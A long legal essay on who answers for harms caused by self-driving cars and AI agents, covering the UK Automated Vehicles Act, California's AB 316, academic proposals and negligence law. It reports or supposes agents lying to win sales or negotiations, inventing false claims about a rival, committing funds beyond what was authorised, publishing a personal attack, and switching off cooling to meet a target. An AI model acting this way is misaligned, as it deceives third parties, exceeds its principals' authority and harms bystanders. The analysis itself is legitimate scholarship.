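If the commuter's car runs a red light, it commits a "traffic infraction", meaning it did something that would be an offence if a person had been in control. In deciding this, the regulator must assume that "nothing can be proved about the mental state" of that imaginary driver. Most traffic offences can still count as infractions under this assumption. Speeding requires no proof of intent, and dangerous driving depends on how the driving compares with that of a competent and careful driver. An offence that requires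 intent, such as using a car to murder someone, can't be a traffic infraction.

The Act lets a regulator take action against the company for the car's infractions, without transferring a driver's guilty mind to the company or convicting it of dangerous driving. After a single infraction, the regulator can order the company to prevent similar ones or to compensate road users, even for inconvenience or annoyance. It can also impose a financial penalty, which regulations may link to the company's turnover, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. But it can't issue those orders or penalties to the company if the infraction resulted entirely from a licensed operator breaking its own duties.

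The criminal process in Arizona led only to the safety driver's conviction and did nothing to make Uber change its software. The British regulator could order a company to fix such a fault or take its cars off the road. A serious objection to relying on the regulator is that a family whose relative was killed by a self-driving car may find a financial penalty a poor substitute for a criminal trial, because a conviction expresses public condemnation in a way that a regulator's notice doesn't.

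### When the company misleads the regulator

Under the Act, a company commits a criminal offence if it gives the regulator false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information it must provide. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone knew the information was false, but the company has a defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

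A separate offence requires intent. Anyone, including an individual engineer, can commit it by destroying, suppressing or altering safety information to keep it from the regulator.

| What went wrong | Who answers | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | The self-driving entity, through regulatory sanctions | None |
| The user-in-charge relies on an obviously dangerous car | The user, for a crime | None, but the danger must have been obvious to a competent and careful user |
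| The company gives the regulator false safety information | The company, for a crime | None, but due diligence is a defence |
| Someone destroys safety information | That person, for a crime | An intention to keep accurate information from the regulator |
| A senior manager goes along with the company's information offence | The manager, for the same crime | Consent or connivance |

These information offences carry up to five years in prison for individuals. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The government can also require the company to nominate an individual responsible for its information. If the company commits an offence, that person is also guilty unless they prove that they exercised due diligence themselves.

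Suppose a company's software can't recognise pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing, as Uber's couldn't, but its application for authorisation says the software can detect all pedestrians. If the car later kills someone crossing in the middle of a street, a prosecutor can charge the company regardless of who was in the driver's seat. To defend itself, the company has to show that it properly checked whether the description was true, even if its managers believed it.

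This largely removes the advantage that knowledge-based rules give to developers who never look for their products' failures. The Act also protects employees who answer the regulator's questions under a formal notice. Prosecutors generally can't use those answers against the employee, except in a case about offences such as giving false information. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such protection for the internal memos in which their staff record the risks of a test.

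### How much of the Act is in force?

Nobody in Britain has yet been a user-in-charge, because the rules on authorisation, immunity and sanctions were not yet in force in the version of the Act updated to June 2026. The transport secretary can't authorise any car until the safety principles take effect. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the principles would come before it for approval in 2027. The UK government aims to implement the Act that year, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

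A few parts of the Act already apply. Since January 2026, the existing crimes of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software. A permit scheme for automated taxis and buses came into force on 15 May (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "driverless" or "self-driving" to market a vehicle to the public unless the government has listed or authorised it as self-driving. "Autopilot" isn't among the restricted words, but the Act contains an offence of misleading users about whether a vehicle can drive itself.

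That distinction matters to anyone behind the wheel of a car that seems to drive itself. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 under an older licensing route that requires a human driver. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible while the software drives. Vasquez was in a similar position.

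The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found in October that fully driverless passenger services had not yet launched anywhere in Europe. At that time, no operator had completed even the first stage of the new permit process in London. The government grants the permits, but Transport for London must consent to any service in the city. The committee wants Transport for London to have the licensing power.

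### California sends the ticket to the manufacturer

California already has driverless taxis on its streets. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo taxi after it made an illegal U-turn. They let it go because there was no driver to ticket.

Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can investigate and restrict or suspend the company's permit. The notice itself doesn't impose a fine.

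In California, as in Britain, the police can act without first identifying a careless engineer. California's approach is narrower because it concerns cars operating without a human driver and works mainly by alerting the regulator. It would not have helped Riad, whose car required him to drive.

### Would a similar law work for office agents?

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, uses the British Act as a model for AI agents in general. It proposes five levels of autonomy and suggests that liability should rest mainly with users at levels 1 to 3 and move away from them at levels 4 and 5, because a person with less control can do less to prevent harm.

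Under the Act, a carmaker or software developer isn't guilty of the driving offence, so the brief overstates the law when it describes the company as "directly liable" for offences that result from how the car drives. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to copy the model, because Parliament never had to decide how a developer could have a driver's state of mind.

Interface acknowledges that agents have no comparable authorisation scheme. The commuter can read her novel because the government has tested a specific car for a specific kind of road. The café owner had no such assurance about the agent that asked for the refund, so it is reasonable to expect the owner to take more care in choosing and supervising it. Nor does any public register identify one company as responsible for the agent. A coding agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a third's tools,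 and its deployer can change any of them overnight.

A handover is easier to provide for a coding agent than for a car. Many agents already ask for approval before a risky step, and an agent that gets no answer can usually stop and wait, which is simpler than bringing a car to a safe halt on a motorway. But the car's warning returns control to someone who knows how to drive, while a user who approves a command they don't understand hasn't taken control in any useful sense. Most agents also decide for themselves which steps are risky enough to ask about, whereas the British authorisation must specify how a feature is switched on and off, so that investigators can tell which feature was driving at any moment.

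Interface also warns that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to escape liability. The duties of the user-in-charge suggest a way to prevent that. An agent's user could be exempt from liability for the means it chose, but lose that protection by disabling its safeguards, using it for a task it wasn't approved for, or ignoring an obvious sign that it was dangerous. The café owner who ignored a complaint in February about an invented fault would have lost the protection by the time the agent lied about the chairs in May.

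Driving is a bounded task, and that is the hardest part of driving law to copy for other agents. A car steers, brakes and accelerates, and traffic law defines most driving offences without reference to anyone's state of mind. An office agent can send emails, sign contracts, copy pictures and probe other people's computers. Direct copyright infringement would fit the British method fairly well because it requires no guilty mind, but fraud and computer intrusion would not, because they do require one. A regulator that had to assume nothing could be proved about an imaginary salesperson's state of mind could never find that the furniture supplier's agent had committed fraud, however false its ten-year guarantee was. Legislators would have to define honest selling by behaviour, as the draft safety principles do for careful driving, or let a court judge the agent's words as if a person had chosen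 them.

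## Can the law impute an agent's apparent intent to the people behind it?

If a court judges an agent's words as if a person had chosen them, it still has to decide which person. The furniture supplier's agent invented a guarantee as though it were trying to win the sale. Several proposals would keep intent requirements in the law by attributing this kind of apparent intention to a person behind the agent.

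### California removes one excuse

The simplest proposal treats every agent as an instrument of whoever uses or supplies it. American contract law already works roughly this way. Software can commit a company to a purchase that no employee has seen, because the company chose to let software make purchases.

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies a similar idea to lawsuits over harm. It created *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that someone else was at fault.

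The section doesn't mention states of mind, so a plaintiff who sues for fraud still has to prove scienter. A defendant who answers "nobody here knew" is denying the claim, not offering an excuse for it. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists the state's existing law on deceit, which requires wilful deception, and AB 316 didn't change that law. In a Californian court, the furniture supplier couldn't blame its agent for inventing the guarantee, but it could still say that no manager knew about the guarantee, and the hotel's fraud claim would probably fail as before.

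A log showing that the agent came up with the guarantee unprompted could support both the argument that the agent acted alone, which the supplier is not allowed to make, and the permitted argument that the managers did not know about the guarantee. Judges will have to decide what a jury can use the log for.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, describes it as applying to civil defendants, so it has no effect on prosecutions. It also treats developers and users alike, so a court has to divide responsibility between them by other means.

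### Presuming that a program means what it does

Ayres and Balkin (2024) would go much further in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule normally requires a person to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program behaved reasonably.

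Ayres and Balkin base their main argument on why the law sometimes requires proof of a defendant's actual thoughts. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that someone accused of making online threats had some understanding of how threatening the messages were. Justice Kagan reasoned that, without this requirement, people unsure where the legal line fell would censor themselves. The law therefore tolerates some harmful speech to protect everyone's freedom to speak. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no such freedom and won't censor itself for fear of a lawsuit, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

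But the program is never the defendant. Ayres and Balkin call human beings "the real parties in interest", and human beings can be frightened into silence. Suppose a campaign group uses an agent to research and post criticism of a senator's expenses. American law requires a public figure who sues for defamation to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A volunteer who carelessly got a figure wrong would not be liable. Under the proposal, the group could be liable if its agent made the same mistake. Ayres and Balkin want to stop people from reducing their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI, but in this case their proposal would hold the group to a higher duty for using an AI than for using a volunteer.

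Ayres and Balkin partly avoid this problem by keeping the ordinary rules for a person who reads an AI's output and then publishes it. They add that this person should take reasonable care to check it, and that writing a prompt to produce damaging claims about a public figure, true or not, should count as actual malice. None of this protects the group if its agent posts without asking. They could reply that the group should have read the post first. That is reasonable for one post a week, but an agent that answers thousands of people a day would be useless if someone had to read every answer first.

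The presumption is also broader than the tort rule cited for it, which treats a result as intended if the actor knows it is certain or substantially certain. If an agent lies in one conversation out of a hundred, lies are foreseeable, but a lie in any particular conversation is far from certain. Presuming that the agent meant to win the sale also does not establish that anyone knew the guarantee was false.

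A prosecutor could not rely on such a presumption against a person. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because the prosecution has to prove intent. English law has left the question of intent to the jury since 1967.

The proposal makes more sense for civil claims, and the two applications Ayres and Balkin discuss in detail, defamation and copyright, are both civil. In copyright, they would let AI companies claim fair use only if the companies took reasonable steps to prevent infringement. They also cite a 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance that would have removed the scienter requirement for securities violations unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The bill's approach is more transparent than a presumption about what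 a program intends, because it explicitly replaces the intent requirement with a test of precautions.

### If the agent were an employee

A company is vicariously liable for a fraud that its salesperson commits to win an order, even if its managers knew nothing about it. The AI sales agent does the same job, so it seems natural to apply the same rule.

However, the salesperson knew the statement was false, so the employer is liable for a fraud that was already complete. An AI agent can make the same false statement without any knowledge that a court would recognise. The employee analogy can still make a company liable for wrongs that require no guilty mind, but it works for fraud only if a court first treats the agent itself as having known the truth.

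It is also unclear who the employer would be, since the developer, deployer and user each control part of what the agent does. Courts have faced a similar problem with workers whom one company lends to another. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver injured a man. The stevedores could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane, so the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable. A user who sets only a goal is in much the same position as the stevedores. A court does not always have to pick one employer, however. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the English Court of Appeal held two companies vicariously liable for the same worker.

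Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, also looks for whoever controlled the method, but compares the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor and leaves the method to them generally isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs. Yao applies this to Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao thinks a general request like this doesn't authorise such a large commitment, and that the developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent make it without confirmation.

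Gervais and Nay draw the opposite conclusion from agency law, the body of rules about people who act for others. Someone who gives an agent broad discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it, so a vaguer instruction means more liability. Both rules exist, and the result depends on whether the agent is more like an employee or a contractor.

One weakness of the contractor comparison is that nobody can sue the agent. The law can release a contractor's customer from liability because the victim can still sue the contractor, who is often insured. Yao's approach is therefore most convincing for a consumer who uses a finished product from a company that can pay damages, and less convincing for a business that wrote the agent's instructions and connected the agent to its own email.

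An employer isn't liable when an employee abandons the job for private purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao would similarly release the user when an agent replaces the user's goal with another, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. To decide whether the agent replaced the goal, a court would check its log for a chain of steps connecting the user's goal to the harm. Such a chain usually exists when an agent lies to make a sale, so the user usually wouldn't be released, even if they didn't want the agent to lie.

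A harder case arose in February 2026, when a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on them after its contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about its work, and hadn't read the post. Yao thinks the agent began within its task but departed from it when it wrote the attack. With a human employee, a court can at least look for a private motive, but a log may not show whether the agent departed from its task, since the agent's recorded reasons can differ from what produced its behaviour.

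Employer liability is also meant to encourage supervision. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents whose decisions are extremely fast and hard to interpret. But a deployer that can't follow each decision can still limit what the agent can send.

### Fifty broken servers

Courts treat persistence as a sign of purpose, so Gervais and Nay tested how persistently agents behave. They asked an agent to build a web server that required users to log in, then obstructed it with missing software, file permission errors, network conflicts and corrupted settings. They randomized the order and severity of these faults across fifty trials.

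The agent never switched to a different goal, even in trials where it gave up, and it hardly ever just repeated a failed command. Its completion rate was highest when all four kinds of fault occurred together, apparently because small repairs were hopeless and it had to find a completely different approach. In some trials, it changed programming languages.

In a second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One had instructions to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. They agreed every time, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds. They also invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

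Gervais and Nay acknowledge that the tests were controlled and don't represent all AI systems. They don't name the model or compare it with people doing the same tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with minimal human steering.

A larger problem is that the first experiment measured persistence towards a lawful goal. The researchers wanted a server, and the agent kept trying to build one. In the health economist's case, a prosecutor would need evidence of an intention to enter a computer without permission, and an agent's repeated attempts to obtain a table show only that it is pursuing the table. The negotiation experiment is more relevant because the agents said false things to get better terms, although the law tolerates much bluffing about budgets.

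These results are more useful as evidence of what people knew. A company that has read them and still lets an agent negotiate unsupervised can't easily claim it didn't know the agent might mislead someone. Gervais and Nay make this argument themselves, and it supports a finding of recklessness without attributing intention to the agent.

They propose that courts consider five factors when deciding whether to treat an agent's behaviour as intentional:

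- how much the agent decided for itself
- whether it kept to its goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky the setting was.

The same behaviour could count as intentional in a negligence or product liability case but not in a criminal one. The last three factors have little to do with intent. Being hard to explain or working in a hospital doesn't make an agent more purposeful. These may be good reasons to hold somebody liable, but a court could cite them directly, without calling the behaviour intentional. The first factor fits criminal law particularly badly, because the more an agent decides for itself, the less its user usually knows.

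### Tracing the agent's behaviour back to people

Mukherjee and Chang use the agent as evidence of what people chose. Their framework, Operational Agency, has three parts.

| What a court examines | What it stands for | Example of evidence against a developer |
|---|---|---|
| The goals that people built into the system | Intent | Training that rewards the agent for getting around copyright protection |
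| The system's ability to predict outcomes | Foresight | Logged warnings that a step was probably unlawful |
| The system's safeguards | Care | A filter that users can easily bypass, when a better one was available |

They divide responsibility by drawing a graph in which people, companies and agents are points, and arrows show who influenced whom. The court labels each arrow with the kind of influence and gives it a heavy, moderate or light weight. In their example of CreatorBot, the agent that starts ScraperBot to collect material from the web, the developer's arrow is heavy because the developer rewarded speed over legal compliance and ignored its own test results. The user's arrow is light if the user asked for a market report, but heavy if the user told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

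Inferring people's intent from what they reward an agent for is more promising than inferring it from the agent's behaviour, because they choose the rewards. A court already did something similar with Coscia, inferring his intent from how he had specified his trading programs would work. A goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" would be weaker evidence of intent, and Mukherjee and Chang think it might show recklessness or negligence instead.

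But the graph doesn't calculate anything. Mukherjee and Chang leave the weights to the judge or jury, and two experts could draw different graphs of the same case. Their account of foresight is also too broad. They argue that a developer who trains a model on material describing a risk can't later claim ignorance of it. Developers train large models on much of the public internet, so by that reasoning they know about almost every risk anyone has described.

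### Could the agent's own company be the defendant?

Some scholars would allow the AI system itself to be a defendant. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), published by Google DeepMind, describes legal personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can divide up. A legislature could therefore let courts sanction an AI system without deciding whether it is conscious.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can establish which agent was responsible, and some of the agents no longer exist.

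One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, so a victim could trace it to the human owners. The AIs in charge would have a reason to obey the law and guard the certificate, because paying damages would use up money and computing power they need for their goals. This argument requires only that AIs respond to losses, whether or not they have minds.

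Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, disagrees, saying that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates" (quoted in Pearson, *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*). That seems too strong, because agents can respond to costs. In the Harvard vending machine experiment, some agents dismissed refund requests because considering them cost money. But they saved money by treating customers worse, and an A-corp that expected to escape detection might do the same.

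Rajagopalan's historical argument is better. In a paper whose summary appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Rajagopalan points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all exercised legal personality through human officeholders, whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An agent given only personhood could be named in a lawsuit, but it would have no representative or assets, and there would be no way to make it stop. The A-corp answers much of this objection because it has assets and human owners. Rajagopalan would get similar benefits without a new legal person by borrowing from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. Agents would have to be registered, someone would have to prove they could pay for any harm, and an agent could be suspended.

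*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes a similar approach. Under its design, nobody could register an agent whose ownership was unclear, and an agent that lost contact with its owner would lose its authority to act.

Argentina's government has proposed going further than A-corps. Its bill would allow "non-human corporations" with no shareholders, though a human would still have to answer for their debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection that the threat of prison can't deter an AI. A reply on the website of Argentina's Presidencia de la Nación argues that greater risks make legal personality more useful, because it identifies the assets attached to an activity.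 This answers the question of compensation well but doesn't address crimes that deserve prison. Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have passed laws against AI personhood.

Legal personhood also wouldn't supply the missing state of mind. If AIs run a company, there may be no employees whose knowledge a court can attribute to it, so a legislature would have to declare that information held by an AI counts as the company's knowledge. It could already make the same rule for the furniture supplier without creating a new kind of legal person.

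### An email about a rival's chairs

The furniture supplier now lets shops that stock its chairs use its sales agent, which runs on another company's model. The supplier's standing instructions tell the agent to stress safety advantages over competing brands. A shop owner asks the agent to win orders from local hotels. The agent emails twelve of them to say that a rival's chairs failed a fire test. The test never took place, and two hotels cancel their orders with the rival. Nobody at the shop or the supplier read the emails.

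If the rival is a small workshop, it generally has to prove only negligence under American law. The supplier is the obvious defendant because it told the agent to compare safety records and let the agent send the results unchecked. AB 316 prevents the supplier from blaming the agent's autonomy, and the rival may not need any of the other proposals. The shop owner has a better defence than the supplier because the owner made an ordinary request using a tool from a trusted supplier.

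The developer would be harder to hold liable. In 2023, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, finding among other things that Walters had not shown negligence. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. A developer whose agent sends claims straight to hotels can't rely as heavily on warnings to users, because the hotels never see those warnings.

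The proposals matter more if the rival is a famous brand that a court treats as a public figure. The rival would then have to prove actual malice, and nobody at any of the three companies knew about the email. The table assumes they remain unaware of it.

| Proposal | Developer | Supplier (deployer) | Shop owner (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Not liable | Probably not liable, unless its instructions showed reckless disregard for the truth | Not liable |
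| Ayres and Balkin | Liable if it designed the agent carelessly | Probably liable for careless deployment | Liable if it was unreasonable not to check |
| Employee analogy | Possibly liable, if it controlled how the agent worked | Probably liable, if the court treats the agent as knowing the claim was false | Unlikely on Yao's view, more likely on Gervais and Nay's |
| Gervais and Nay's factors | Possibly liable through its design choices | Probably liable | Less likely to be liable |
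| Operational Agency | Depends on its training goals and test results | Heavy arrow, but the rival must still prove malice | Light arrow |
| A-corp owned by the supplier | Not liable as owner | The A-corp pays if the law treats it as knowing; the supplier pays if it could reasonably have prevented the email | Not liable |

To use the employee analogy, the rival could ask the sales agent a neutral question, as researchers did to tell lies from errors in customer service agents. If the agent answers that it has no record of a failed fire test, a court would have some basis for saying that it invented the claim. But the answer might change with the wording of the question or an update to the model.

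Ayres and Balkin's proposal would hold the supplier liable most directly, but it removes the protection that the actual malice standard gives careless speakers. That is easier to justify for a sales email than for a campaign group's criticism of a senator. American law already offers the rival a similar claim under the Lanham Act, which lets a company sue a competitor for false advertising without proving intent to deceive. The rival would still have to show that twelve emails count as advertising.

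However, the rival can prove actual malice under existing law if one of the hotels replies that the fire test never happened, and the shop owner reads the reply but still lets the agent send the same claim to twenty more hotels. The rival can also prove it if the owner originally asked the agent to frighten hotels away from the rival "whether or not it's true".

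## What would a developer's duty of care require?

A developer that never heard about its agent's false fire-test emails has a good defense against a claim that requires actual malice, but a weaker one against a claim of negligence. In a negligence case, the court considers what precautions the developer owed to the people its agent might harm and whether the developer took them, regardless of its intent.

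Suppose a cold-storage company tells an AI agent to cut its electricity bill by a tenth. A developer built the agent, and a facilities firm deployed it and connected it to the building's controls. One hot weekend, although nobody told it to, the agent switches off a storeroom's cooling for eleven hours, and a drug wholesaler's vaccines spoil.

The wholesaler can sue any of the three companies. It has to prove that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company breached that duty and so caused the wholesaler's loss, and that the company could have foreseen that kind of loss.

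### Who can expect care from a developer?

The wholesaler has no contract with the developer, but it probably doesn't need one. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a car's wooden wheel collapsed and the owner was injured. Buick argued that it owed care only to the dealer it had sold the car to. New York's highest court disagreed, because a carelessly built car obviously endangers whoever drives it. Buick hadn't made the wheel, but the court held that the company should have inspected it. A facilities firm that builds its service on somebody else's agent can expect similar treatment.

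Courts are much more cautious about allowing negligence claims for purely financial losses. The hotel that bought chairs because of an invented guarantee lost money, but the agent damaged nothing the hotel already owned. The hotel might have a claim against the furniture supplier for a careless misstatement, but the agent's developer probably owed the hotel no duty of care. Negligence law is therefore a better substitute for criminal intent when an agent damages property than when it gives false information that causes only financial loss.

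### When is a $2 million safeguard worth it?

American judges often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of taking precautions (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). An owner who fails to take precautions is careless if B is less than the expected harm, P × L.

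Suppose the agent manages 10,000 buildings, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of an accident that costs $100,000 on average. The expected harm is 10,000 × 0.005 × $100,000, or $5 million a year. For $2 million a year, the developer could make the agent get a person's approval before it sets any temperature outside a fixed range. That would lower the chance of an accident to 0.1% and the expected harm to $1 million. The safeguard prevents $4 million of harm for $2 million, so reasonable care requires it.

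The safeguard's cost should be compared with the harm it prevents, not with the whole $5 million. If the same approval step cost $4.5 million, the developer could reasonably leave it out.

Few juries do this arithmetic, and most defendants, like a barge owner asked how often barges break loose, could only guess at the numbers. A developer can get a better estimate of how often an agent fails by running it through the same task thousands of times before selling it.

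A developer also can't justify omitting a safeguard just by showing that its competitors omit it too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This matters for AI agents because their developers have had little time to establish good customs.

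### If nobody could have seen it coming

The answer changes if the harm was unforeseeable, because a court counts only the risks that a reasonable developer would have recognised at the time of the decision. If no agent had ever switched off equipment to meet a target, and no sensible test would have revealed the problem, the foreseeable harm was zero and the developer wasn't careless, even though the wholesalers still lose $5 million a year.

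| What a reasonable developer could foresee | Cost of the precaution | Foreseeable harm it prevents | Does reasonable care require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million a year, which an approval step would cut to $1 million | $2 million | $4 million | Yes |
| The remaining $1 million, which a night shift watching every building would cut to $200,000 | $3 million | $800,000 | No |
| Nothing, because the behaviour was new and no sensible test would have revealed it | $2 million | None | No |
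| $5 million again, once reports of spoiled stock arrive | $2 million | $4 million | Yes, from then on |

Harm can be legally foreseeable even if the developer never looked for it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held makers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had to test their products. Hand's formula also applies to tests. If a $100,000 test has a one in ten chance of revealing the cooling problem, and fixing the problem would save a net $2 million, the test is worth $200,000 on average. Skipping such a test can therefore breach the duty of care, although it helps a developer under rules based on actual knowledge.

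A developer can be liable without having foreseen exactly how the agent would cause harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in Edinburgh with paraffin lamps around it. A boy took a lamp inside, it fell, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns are a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children play. Spoiled stock is similarly foreseeable when an agent controls refrigeration, whether the agent misreads a sensor or turns off the cooling to save money.

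Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the court describes it. The wholesaler's lawyer will look for a description that matches something in the developer's test results. It will fall between "agents sometimes cause damage," which makes every harm foreseeable, and "this agent will switch off this storeroom on a Saturday," which makes none foreseeable.

### Would the safeguard have saved the vaccines?

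The wholesaler must also show that it would probably have kept its vaccines if the developer had taken care. The approval step would have prevented four out of five such accidents, which is good evidence that it would have prevented this one. If it would have prevented only two out of five, each wholesaler could fail to prove causation, even though the developer's carelessness had caused some of them to lose their stock.

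Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, argues that courts already deal with the problem of proving what would have happened otherwise in medical malpractice cases, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A patient whose doctor missed a tumour has to show what would have happened with a correct diagnosis, even though nobody can rerun the illness. The wholesaler is better placed than the patient because an expert may be able to rerun the agent with and without the approval step.

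The developer would have difficulty arguing that the agent's own decision caused the loss. A person's free and deliberate act can sometimes break the chain of causation, but an agent isn't a person, and California's AB 316 forbids the argument that an AI acted autonomously. If the facilities firm had switched off the approval step to reduce complaints, the developer could more plausibly argue that this human decision caused the loss.

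### Defective agents

The wholesaler could also claim that the agent itself is a defective product. Many American states follow a test that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under that test, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. The plaintiff normally has to identify the alternative. The test is close to Hand's, but the court examines the product instead of the maker's conduct. California also lets some plaintiffs win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

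The obvious alternative for the cooling system is the approval step. If a sales agent lies, a plaintiff could point to another model as the alternative. In the tests of customer service agents with a business incentive, one model lied in more than half of cases and another never did, which suggests that honest agents are feasible. The developer would answer that the honest model costs more or does the job less well, and the court would have to compare the two models.

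Herbosch suggests treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, which would help plaintiffs because a maker is liable for such defects however careful it was. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in a bottle. The idea fits a case where the training data contained corrupted files that the developer never meant to include, but not one where the developer trained an agent exactly as planned and it turned out to give too much weight to electricity bills.

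Courts have often refused to treat information and services as products. The leading case on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google for negligence and product liability, among other claims.

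In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not for complaints about ideas the characters expressed. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but Conway declined to hold at that stage that those words were speech.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and didn't disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it. Her distinction would make the cold-storage case fairly easy, since turning off a cooling system doesn't express an idea. The furniture supplier's false guarantee is harder, because the harm came from the agent's words.

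### Designing an agent to refuse

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that, at least in high-stakes settings, the law should require developers to build agents that refuse to act illegally even when their users order it. An agent loyal only to its user, which they call an "AI henchman", would obey the law when breaking it wasn't worth the risk, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit.

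O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or making them legal persons. They argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Human agents already work under a similar rule, because their duty to obey an employer covers only lawful instructions. Under the proposal, people would keep their own obligations, including a duty to make sure that the AI agents they develop, deploy or use follow the law.

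An agent of this kind would refuse the café owner who told it to say the chairs were cracked. But fraud also requires a guilty mind. If an agent can't have one, a critic could argue that it can't commit fraud, so a duty to obey fraud law would not constrain it.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many legal states of mind describe dispositions to act, which software can have. A court could treat an agent as knowing any information someone gave it while it worked. The court could infer what the agent intended from the agent's instructions, training and written reasoning. They think judges should choose whichever approach best protects the public, and need not settle whether the agent has a mind.

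They also suggest a way around the problem. An agent that never makes a false statement to obtain money complies with the law against doing so, whatever its mental state, if it has one. For agents that do make such statements, legislators could create a parallel offence, "deceptive business practice*" (the asterisk is the paper's). The agent would commit it if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

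This half of the proposal is more useful because a developer can test an agent for false statements but not for guilty intent. It also brings the law back to negligence, with the agent in place of the careless person. Because the agent can't pay damages or go to prison, the law has to rely mainly on the developer's duty to design it properly.

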